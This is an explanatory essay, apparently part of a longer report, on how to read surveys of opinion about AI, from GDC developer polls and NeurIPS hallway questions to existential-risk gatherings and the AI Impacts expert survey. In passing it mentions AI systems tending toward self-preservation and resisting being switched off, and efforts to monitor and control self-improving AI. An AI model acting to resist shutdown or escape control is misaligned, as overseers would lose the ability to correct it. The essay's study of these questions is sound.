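The main answers to the question about AI are that its impact on the game industry is positive, mixed or negative. The figures come from GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024), GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025), the January 2026 report and GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year* (2026), which covers the November edition. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

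| Edition | Respondents | Positive | Mixed | Negative | None of these | Negative, as a share of the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 3,000 | 21% | 57% | 18% | 4% | 19% |
| 2025 | Over 3,000 | 13% | 51% | 30% | 6% | 32% |
| January 2026 | Over 2,300 | 7% | 30% | 52% | 11% | 58% |
| November 2026 | 2,600 | 8% | 35% | 55% | 2% | 56% |

GDC's State of the Industry survey has two editions for 2026 because GDC moved publication from January to November (Wagner, 2026, *GDC State of the Industry Survey Moves to November*). The 52% figure is often described as a 2026 result, but respondents gave those answers between 4 November and 5 December 2025 (GamesBeat, *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views*).

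### How much of the rise is real?

Repeating a survey question can show how opinion is changing even when the sample is unrepresentative. If critics of AI were keener to answer, and a survey therefore overstated their share by ten points every year, a measured rise from 30% to 50% would still correspond to a true rise from 20% to 40%. The comparison is reliable only if the pollster keeps the wording and the recruitment the same, and GDC changed both.

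In 2024 the Game Developers Conference survey asked what impact generative AI *will have* on the industry, but from 2025 it asked what impact AI *is having*. A designer who expected a mixed impact in the long run but thought the impact so far was bad could have moved from "mixed" to "negative" without changing their mind.

For the January 2026 edition, GDC moved to a new survey platform that chose questions according to each person's job, location and employment. It also tried to recruit more investors, marketers and executives. The report warns that reliable comparisons with earlier years won't be possible until 2027. It still lists the 52% alongside the earlier 30% and 18%, and GDC's announcement had the heading "Opinions on Generative AI Hit a New Low".

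Between the two 2026 editions, shown in the last two columns of the table, the share of people who chose none of the three main answers dropped from 11% to 2%, perhaps because GDC changed the options or who saw the question. Among those who chose one of the three, the negative share went from 58% to 56%. So the rise from 52% to 55% in the negative share of all respondents probably doesn't reflect further souring, and opinion seems to have been roughly stable during 2026.

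The change of tense can't explain the earlier rise in concern. Between 2024 and 2025, before the redesign, the share of developers who were "very concerned" about the ethics of generative AI rose from 42% to 51%. Looking only at programmers removes some of the effect of a changing mix of jobs. In 2024 they were among the groups more likely to expect a positive impact, but by January 2026, 59% of them called the impact negative, more than the average.

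If the attempt to recruit more business people had any effect, it should have made the results more favourable, since 19% of executives saw a positive impact from generative AI compared with 7% of respondents overall. Opinion among people who answer this survey very likely turned against generative AI, though the exact size of the shift is unknown.

It is less certain that the same is true of the whole industry. According to PocketGamer.biz's *GDC survey*, GDC cautions that the November edition leans towards North America and probably drew more people affected by layoffs. About 34% of respondents had lost a job in the past two years. Layoffs may distort the AI results less than expected, because GDC found in 2025 that laid-off developers were no more likely than others to have concerns about AI. That may have changed, since some respondents to the January 2026 edition blamed AI tools for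 layoffs.

The lean towards North America probably matters more. Americans made up 58% of respondents in 2025, 54% in January 2026 and 63% in November. An earlier GDC study found that 70% of Asian studios used generative AI, compared with 42% of developers in North America. A survey with more Asian developers would probably have been more favourable to generative AI.

### Disliking AI and wanting it slowed

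GDC's question, like Pew's question about excitement and concern, measures general mood, not how fast respondents want AI to progress. In 2025 their main concerns were intellectual property theft, energy use, the quality of AI output, bias and regulation. Slower progress would do little about intellectual property theft for artists whose work is already in the training data.

People who dislike generative AI may still use it. The share of respondents who use it at work rose from 31% in 2024 to 40% in November 2026, while the share who view it negatively roughly tripled. In the January 2026 edition, an artist in Ukraine called AI theft but said they had to use it or lose their job. A poll that measured only use would have made the industry look increasingly enthusiastic.

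The written answers also change from year to year in ways that a fixed set of options can't capture. In November 2026, several respondents said for the first time that relying on AI could erode their skills, a fear much like the one Cornelia Smit described to CBS at Dreamforce.

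## NeurIPS: reporting from the floor and questions put to passers-by

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is an annual machine-learning conference, usually held in December. It began in 1987 and remained a fairly small meeting of specialists for a long time, with 1,354 attendees in 2010 and 3,852 in 2015, according to NeurIPS (2025). In December 2025, about 24,500 people attended in San Diego and another 463 attended a parallel meeting in Mexico City. The organisers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers, about one in four.

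The people in the hall are a more mixed group than those who wrote the papers. Companies give talks and demonstrations, and some people come mainly to find a job. A reporter who stops someone in the corridor might be talking to a professor, a doctoral student or a recruiter. The conference's growth also complicates comparisons over time. Even if everyone from the 2015 meeting had returned, more than 20,000 of the people in San Diego would have been newcomers, so the mood of the hall could change a great deal even if no one changed their mind.

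### Two posters in 5,630

Alex Reisner, who reported on the 2025 meeting for The Atlantic, argued that researchers mostly work on tangible problems, while public talk about AI is largely about imagined ones. As evidence, he wrote that only two of the 5,630 posters presenting papers mentioned AGI. NeurIPS lists 5,290 posters, but the share is about 0.04% with either total.

A second reporter had a similar impression. Hemmadi (2025), in *Nobody is talking about a bubble*, wrote that people in the hallways talked about how AI systems work and how to make them work better. The investors at Cerebral Valley, by contrast, talked a lot about whether AI companies were overpriced.

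*My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* is the account of a researcher who went partly to meet others working on AI safety and to present a poster at a workshop on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The San Diego site had 55 workshops, and a count of posters in the main programme would not include work presented at them.

The dangers of AI also came up on the main stage, where the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote called "Are We Having the Wrong AI Nightmares?" to nearly 10,000 people, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). That is about four in ten of those in San Diego. Many people go to keynotes whatever the subject, so the size of the audience is only weak evidence of interest in AI's dangers, but it is hard to believe that the subject was absent from the conference.

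### What a missing word shows

Reisner's count is decent evidence of what researchers work on, but I think it shows very little about what they believe. A poster presents one piece of work, so someone who has found a way to train image classifiers with less data has no reason to mention AGI there, whether they expect it in five years or never.

The number of posters that mention AGI is weak evidence of how many teams expect it. For illustration, suppose half of the posters come from teams that expect AGI within 20 years, and one in a thousand of those teams uses the term on its poster. About three posters would mention AGI. The count would be the same if only 5% of the posters came from such teams and one in a hundred of those teams used the term. To estimate beliefs from the posters, we'd need to know how often teams that expect AGI use the term, and nobody has measured that.

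Researchers may well avoid the term "AGI" in their papers, since many associate it with hype and want reviewers to take their work seriously. They can also use many other words for related subjects, such as "reasoning", "agents" and "alignment". Grace and colleagues, who surveyed NeurIPS authors among others, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" and got thousands of forecasts.

Researchers who study word frequency use longer lists of terms. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics at computer security conferences, used groups of related terms and counted any paper that contained at least one of them. It still warns that the results depend on the quality of the lists and that other changes can distort a trend. For example, if a conference starts requiring an ethics section, the word "ethics" will become more common even if nobody cares more about the subject.

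*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75. About 45% of the papers scored 1 ("pure" safety), 46% scored 0 ("pure" ethics), and the rest were mixed. One extra keyword can move a paper out of a pure category, so even this careful method is sensitive to wording.

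A search for one term can't distinguish abstracts that omit a subject from abstracts that use another term for it, so a better design records the subject and the vocabulary separately. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including 19,441 from NeurIPS. It recorded whether each abstract mentions harm to people and whether it uses the language of safety or of ethics for that harm.

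*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) makes a reasonable argument on the other side, that conference papers reveal the field's values because they are short and their authors must make hard choices about what to emphasise. The researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers by hand. I find this persuasive about what the field rewards. If nearly all authors leave AGI out, mentioning it probably doesn't help a paper much. But this doesn't show what people in the field expect to happen by 2040.

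*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched paper titles for ethics keywords and found signs of growing interest at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, but the data for NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML were inconclusive. In 2020 NeurIPS required every author to include a statement of the work's broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed 1,898 of these statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of 300 and found discussion of bias, privacy, jobs and the environment.

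Paper titles at the conference had given no clear sign of interest in ethics, but authors had things to say about consequences once someone asked. When a statement is required, though, authors may write whatever they think reviewers want to see.

Field, who mostly invited NeurIPS authors to his survey, found a similar pattern. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and a third said the same of "the AI alignment problem". Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

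The 77% needs some caution, because it is easy to agree that somebody should be concerned, and 43% of the same respondents thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The least concerned respondents tended to know the fewest safety terms, but the survey can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people read more about them.

### "Do you know what AGI stands for?"

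In late 2024, a researcher who posts online as leogao bet some friends that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI is. At that December's conference in Vancouver, leogao stopped people in the hall and asked what the letters stood for. *My hobby* (leogao, 2026) reports that 24 of the 38 who answered (63%) knew. Most of the others said they didn't know, though a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one said "Amazon general intelligence".

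leogao told people that they could help settle a bet, and asked what AGI stands for rather than what it means. This wording was sensible because a sceptic might refuse to define a term they consider a buzzword but could still say what the letters stand for.

Many readers found the result hard to believe, and the comments under the original post raised several objections:

- One commenter thought that far more than 60% of AI researchers know the term, and that dismissive ones had probably walked away. leogao replied that only two people had said yes and then left without answering, and that the people who said no had seemed confused, not dismissive.
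- Others wondered whether researchers from China or India use a different term. leogao thought this unlikely because nearly all machine-learning papers are in English, but had kept no record of who was a native speaker.
- Someone admitted that they would probably say no themselves, just to hear what the questioner said next.
- The crowd at NeurIPS may now include many people who aren't researchers. This would make the result less surprising, but it would then say less about AI researchers.

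The refusals change the result less than the critics supposed. leogao left the two people who walked away out of the count. Including them would put the share who knew the answer between 60%, if neither knew, and 65%, if both did. Several more people refused to talk. If there were five of them, and they and the two who walked away all knew, the share would be 69%.

The small sample is a bigger problem. For 38 people chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so the true share could be from about 48% to 78%. And leogao did not choose people at random. People presenting posters, for instance, were probably harder to stop than people wandering about. *My hobby* also mentions that people's enthusiasm varied noticeably with who was accompanying leogao.

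leogao repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people. Reisner reported that more than a quarter of them did not know the answer. That may be an improvement on the 37% of 2024, but the difference is within what chance could produce. The repeat makes it much harder to dismiss the original result as a fluke, and it fits Reisner's view that many people in the field pay little attention to the public argument about AGI.

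Whether people know the acronym AGI doesn't show what they expect from AI. Someone who knows it may think that AGI is nonsense, while someone who doesn't may believe that machines will do every job within 20 years.

leogao also asked a small group at ICLR 2025 for their p(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The mean of the 21 answers was 18.7% and the median was 10%. With so few people, the median is simply the eleventh answer in order. The much higher mean suggests that a few people gave very large numbers. The median is double the 5% that Grace and colleagues reported, but a sample of 21 people in a corridor is too small to make much of that.

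### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, usually for about an hour each. Gates presented the standard arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked what the researchers thought of them. The interviews also covered the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), the incentives that might lead a system to resist being switched off, and whether the researchers would be interested in working on alignment.

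This format has a clear advantage over leogao's. Gates could explain AGI to a researcher who had never heard of it and still get a useful answer, and could follow up on vague remarks. Readers can also check remarks in context, since *“AI Risk Discussions” website* announced the release of 83 of the 97 transcripts.

The disadvantage is that an hour of argument can change the opinion the interviewer wants to measure. When Gates's team followed up five to six months later, 51% of the researchers reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a high figure for a single conversation, although people may overstate such effects to be polite to an interviewer they liked. There was no comparison group, so some of the change might have happened anyway. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 can't explain it, because the follow-up took place earlier.

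Gates was also not a neutral interviewer. In a talk about the project, Gates (2022) laid out the case for existential risk before presenting the early results. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) hoped someone else would continue the work and advised that person to be friendly, to know the arguments about AI as well as possible and to have some way of reaching researchers. An interviewer with different skills or opinions might have produced rather different transcripts.

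For these reasons I would not use the interviews to estimate how many researchers are worried about AI. They are much better as a source of objections that researchers actually hold, which is how Field used them. He had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interviews, then turned the top nine into statements for his survey. One was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% of his respondents agreed with it.

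### The 2026 meeting

NeurIPS (2026) has split this year's conference between three cities. The main meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, and satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris follow from 9 December. Most reporters will attend only one, and the crowds may well differ between cities, so impressions from the floor will be even harder to generalise than those from San Diego.

The mood could also have changed since 2025, given the Hugging Face break-in and the argument over slowing down. There are signs of this at smaller events. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes "a strong, dark current of fear and dread bordering on panic" at a gathering of a few hundred people in Berkeley this autumn. But the guests included safety activists as well as researchers and lab executives, and one panel was about how to monitor and stop AI systems that improve themselves. Pariser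 also warns that he saw only a small part of the event.

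## Meetings about AI risk: surveys of attendees and before-and-after polls

People go to NeurIPS for many reasons, including to find a job, but people who go to a meeting about the dangers of AI usually have an opinion on them already, because the organisers invited them for their work or the topic drew them in. Their average answers are therefore a poor guide to what other people think. Polls at these meetings can still show where worried people disagree and whether an event changes their minds.

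A picnic in San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 is a small example of selection by interest. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that an event listing invited people to discuss calls to slow AI down on a Sunday afternoon, and a couple of dozen came. Everyone the reporter interviewed felt a sense of urgency, as one would expect from people who answered that listing, but they wanted different things. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development, while Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation and legal liability for harms. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, supported international cooperation to slow the race but also agreed that safety is "an engineering problem", the phrase Jensen Huang had used at Dreamforce.

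### The Summit on Existential Security

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people due to attend and published the answers of the 59 who consented.

They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Nobody gave less than 5%, the median among researchers in the Grace survey.

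The two questions differ, however. The Summit's question has a deadline and does not mention AI. One respondent said most of their estimate came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count as disempowerment any future in which human preferences still had a major influence. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

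The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2033. About 22% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030, and 73% by 2035. Several said that including manual jobs made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for work done on a computer. The median date is a little later than 2030, the year that founders and investors at Cerebral Valley most often chose, but that audience was guessing when a committee would make an announcement.

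The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents could also pick up to three fields that should get significantly more money and staff. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top, and technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it.

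The organisers found the score of −0.14 surprising for this audience. It came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources. The wording may also have lowered the score. One critic suggested that some respondents had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another, while others had voted for everything to grow. One respondent wrote that all of the problems deserved much more support and that their ratings mostly reflected neglect. So the score doesn't show that respondents worry little about AI escaping human control. The list also had no category for the pace of AI. Another respondent would have added one for "slowdown/pause/moratorium", which combines three policies, and rated it "much more".

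The same critic objected to the whole procedure, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, recommended memos by some of its most prominent proponents, then polled the guests and presented the results as the view of AI safety leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then topped the poll. The critic guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety.

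The organisers conceded that a meeting about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously. They thought the memos had mattered less than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and the memos on risks from AI that obeys its owners received many votes. The organisers also believed, though they lacked full data, that many people had answered the survey before reading any memos.

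This is a reasonable reply about the memos, although the votes can't show whether readers already agreed with an argument or were persuaded by it. The organisers could test this by comparing answers submitted before the memos went out with later ones. The memos are also unlikely to have changed the extinction estimates much, since most of these people had been thinking about that risk for years.

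The guest list is a bigger problem. People who think that AGI is a century away, or that catastrophe is very unlikely, seldom make a career of preventing catastrophe, so the choice of guests affects the forecast dates for AGI as well as the risk estimates. Even within AI safety, the coverage was patchy. Another commenter named five schools of thought outside the organisers' own, including academic machine learning and the group that campaigns for a pause, and an attendee judged that two or three of them were decently represented. The 25% is a fair description of the 59 guests but a doubtful one of "AI safety leaders" in general.

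### Before and after a talk at Harvard

People may also shade their answers towards what they think the surveyor believes. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, raises this possibility about its own findings, because respondents knew that the researcher running it put a high probability on catastrophe. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The same worry applies to the Harvard event mentioned earlier, where MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

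*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a public lecture on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the paper, spoke for about 13 minutes. His co-author Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

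People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after. The main one was the Grace survey's question about extinction or disempowerment, with two changes. Respondents ticked one of seven ranges instead of writing a number, and they had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered before the talk and 113 after it. Kestin and Soares based their main analysis on the 89 people whose answers they could match before and after. When each answer is taken as the midpoint of its range, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the talk, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

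| Heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 |

The bottom row includes one person who had never heard of the subject. Newcomers' opinions moved most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. The movement among self-described experts is based on two people, and Kestin and Soares call that evidence weak. They asked about familiarity only after the event, so an hour of detailed discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

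The matching is the best feature of the design. Suppose that 100 people answer before a talk, half of them putting the risk at 20% and half at 80%, for a mean of 50%. If 30 of the sceptics leave and the other 70 give the same answers afterwards, the mean rises to 63%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person's answers before and after the talk removes this error. At Harvard, 40 of those who answered beforehand did not answer again.

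The matched answers measure the change among those 89 people, about half of the audience. People who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in a second questionnaire, in which case the average change for the whole audience was smaller. As with Gates's interviews, there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard an argument for extinction risk may have felt some pressure to give higher numbers, even anonymously. Nobody followed up with the audience months later, as Gates's team did with its interviewees, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

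The median makes the change look larger than it was. It moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. With ranges this wide, a few people crossing 60% can be enough to move the median by 20 points. The six-point rise in the mean is a better summary.

A before-and-after poll can't measure the views of people who didn't attend. Before Soares spoke, this audience's mean was 34 points above the 16.2% mean among AI researchers who had answered the original question, a gap more than five times the change produced by the event. Besides the make-up of the audience, the changes to the question probably matter a lot. A person who expects governments to step in could consistently put the risk at 60% if nobody interferes and 15% overall. Someone with no firm idea might tick the middle range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", but write a much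 lower number in an empty box.

Another of the Harvard questions allows a cleaner comparison because pollsters had asked it elsewhere in exactly the same words. It asks whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the matched audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of the difference may come from the passage of time, but the audience clearly did not resemble Harvard's students, even though the event was held there. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and 13 were retired.

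*The Wrong Apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026), a newsletter article, reported that 96% of attendees wanted AI risk to be a global priority and that their median estimate for human extinction was 70%. Both figures were collected after the talk, and the article gave none from before it. It also left out the mention of disempowerment and the assumption that nobody interferes. The paper's own abstract contributed to the misleading summary by giving the 70% before the 50%.

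### The Curve, October 2026

The Curve, the Berkeley gathering where Pariser sensed "fear and dread", has a broader guest list than the Summit. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* describes an invitation-only event with a "curated mix of participants". The speakers for 2–4 October 2026 included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. Earlier guests listed in the institute's *Past editions* include the president of a teachers' union and Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually.

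Outsiders know about the 2026 meeting mainly from people who attended. Pariser's account is participant observation, in which the observer takes part and records what people say and do. The organisers published it in their own newsletter and have some interest in a flattering picture, although the phrase "bordering on panic" is unflattering.

Most sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or where that person works. The rule probably makes for franker conversation. A friend at a major AI company told Pariser that the companies had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months but that "nobody has a reasonable plan after that", a statement few employees would make under their own names.

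The rule also makes such remarks hard to weigh. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that several speakers wanted to limit how intelligent future systems may become, and that speakers appeared to agree on this. That would be unremarkable if they all worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had already called for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, but major news if they came from rival companies and the White House. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, can't say which. Readers also can't tell whether he and Pariser heard different people or sat through the same panels, so the two accounts support each other less than they seem to.

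A third participant, the newsletter writer thezvi, described the mood differently in *The Curve Bends You*. He found people "in good spirits" but also wrote that everyone was terrified, and that their fear was the reason for hope. He thinks AI is more likely than not to end in disaster, so he was glad to see company employees frightened enough to speak up. He and Pariser seem to have noticed much the same fear but reacted to it differently.

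Pariser's two visits allow a rough comparison over time. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, his account of the 2025 meeting, he called the atmosphere "slightly doomy" and reported a general sense that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, was a few years away or much longer. In 2026 most people he spoke to seemed to accept a scenario in which AI agents would set the research agenda by the end of 2027. Using the same observer twice removes one source of error, and the Hugging Face break-in gave people a good reason to become more worried. But the guests were selected differently, since *The Curve 2025* (2025) invited applications from anyone interested, whereas the 2026 event was by invitation. More of the 2025 sessions were also on the record, so people may have already had some of the extra fear in 2025 without voicing it.

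The only counts come from boards on which attendees stuck pins to show their opinions. On one board, they rated how important AI will be as a technology, on a scale where a high 8 is comparable to electricity or the internet, 9 to fire or agriculture, and 10 to the rise of the human species. In 2025 most pins were at 10. *Bending the Curve*, thezvi's report on that year, mentioned one attendee as low as 8, until the person who set up the board explained in the comments that this was a starter pin, put there to show how the board worked. In 2026 thezvi's first tally included some pins that were probably spares. After he removed them, the average was still 0.23 lower than in 2025, which he interpreted as a loss of awareness among attendees.

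A change in who attended is at least as likely an explanation. He himself notes that inviting more senior people brought in some who follow AI less closely. Pins carry no names, so nobody can match the two years' answers as Kestin and Soares matched theirs. People could also see others' pins before placing their own, which tends to make answers more alike.

The other 2026 boards only partly support the picture of a conference close to panic. A majority of attendees expected an AI to train a better successor on its own within two years, and many expected it within six months, which fits what Pariser heard. But when asked what future they expected, attendees spread their pins widely, and thezvi, who was looking for gloom, thought them "remarkably optimistic".

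## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

In September 2026 AI Impacts published the newest results from its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the source of the often-quoted 5% chance of extinction or something about as bad. Researchers had answered the questions in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the extinction question had risen to 10%, and respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023.

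Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the survey four times, mostly with the same questions. They write to every author they can reach from a fixed list of leading venues, whereas the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security and The Curve chose their guests. The table gives the year by which the respondents' combined forecast puts a 50% chance on HLMI and on full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

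| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning, so both figures are still cited.

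Headlines about these forecasts often confuse the forecast date with the number of years until it. Portfolio writes that the horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. That is correct, but eight of those 27 years are just elapsed time, and the forecast date moved only 19 years earlier. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* makes the same comparison, describing the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the one from 2016, although the date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

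The rise in the median risk from 5% to 10% also exaggerates the change in opinion, since researchers seem to have become only slightly more worried. People asked for a probability tend to write round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them write 10% or more. Across three versions of the question, 51% did so in 2024, and pooling the published 2023 figures in the same way gives about 47%. The mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

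Some of this small rise could come from changes in who answered. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024 and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed the 23% of respondents it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts had earlier criticised the O'Donovan team for leaving out about 20% of its completed surveys, although the two teams may have had quite different reasons. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the group's own 2023 wave had almost 1,200 more respondents.

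### How the team reaches its respondents

The 2023 wave is the best documented. Grace and colleagues describe the procedure, which went like this:

1. The team collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In 2016 and 2022 it had used only NeurIPS and ICML.
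2. It found email addresses for 20,066 of these people. About 1,600 addresses failed, leaving 18,459 that worked.
3. It announced the survey a few days in advance, then sent the vague invitation, which did not mention risk.
4. It tested whether payment helped. One random group of about 1,000 people received an offer of $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and another received no offer. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered the money to everyone, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.
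5. It sent at least four reminders and closed the survey on 24 October, 13 days after the first invitations.

The 2022 wave was smaller partly because the team wrote to only a random half of the authors. It had collected the addresses with another survey team, and the two teams split them.

The 2023 survey added four venues, which could have changed the results even if no one's opinion had changed. The team checked this by comparing respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the other venues. The two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months, so the new venues don't explain why the date moved from 2060 to 2047.

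Before sending out new questions, the team asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought each one meant as they answered. This can reveal, for example, that people read "feasible" as "in common use". The results on full automation suggest that it does not always prevent such misreadings.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. The team asked each person about four tasks, chosen at random from 39 that ranged from folding laundry to solving famous problems in mathematics, so every task received about 250 forecasts. It also assigned different wordings of the same question at random. The extinction question had three versions, and each respondent received only one. About 650 of the 2,778 respondents answered one of these versions, and some critics mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped the question. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary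 question answered it.

The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 wave, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from. The people closest to the newest models may therefore be the hardest for the survey to reach. In 2023, too, people who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.

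### From three answers to one date

Headlines report that researchers expect HLMI by 2047. The survey team calculates that date in three stages, and it may not be a year that any individual researcher gave.

Each respondent's answers form three pairs of a probability and a number of years. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for HLMI to reach each one. The other half receive three periods and give the probability that HLMI will arrive within each. The periods are 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 years for other milestones. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and the team kept it to keep the waves comparable.

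Second, a computer fits a curve to each person's three points. The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, and two numbers set its shape and scale. It rises from 0% today towards 100%, giving a probability for every year, including years the respondent never considered. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly, so the computer chooses the closest fit.

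Third, the team averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Ana thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a half, a 50% chance within 10 years and a 90% chance within 33. Ben gives 15, 100 and 332 years for the same probabilities. (These invented answers fit the simplest kind of gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens.)

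| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 50% | 75% |

The combined forecast is 26 years, though Ana thinks HLMI will probably have arrived long before then and Ben thinks it probably won't have. The combined forecast is also much earlier than 55 years, the average of their two 50% dates. Once Ana is almost certain, her curve can't rise much further, so Ben's exact date matters less than it would in an ordinary average.

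The method has the same effect on people who answer "never". The team records this answer as 100 million years, so it adds almost nothing to the average in any year, and recording it as a billion years would make no difference. If a tenth of respondents said "never", the others would have to average about 56% before the overall average reached 50%.

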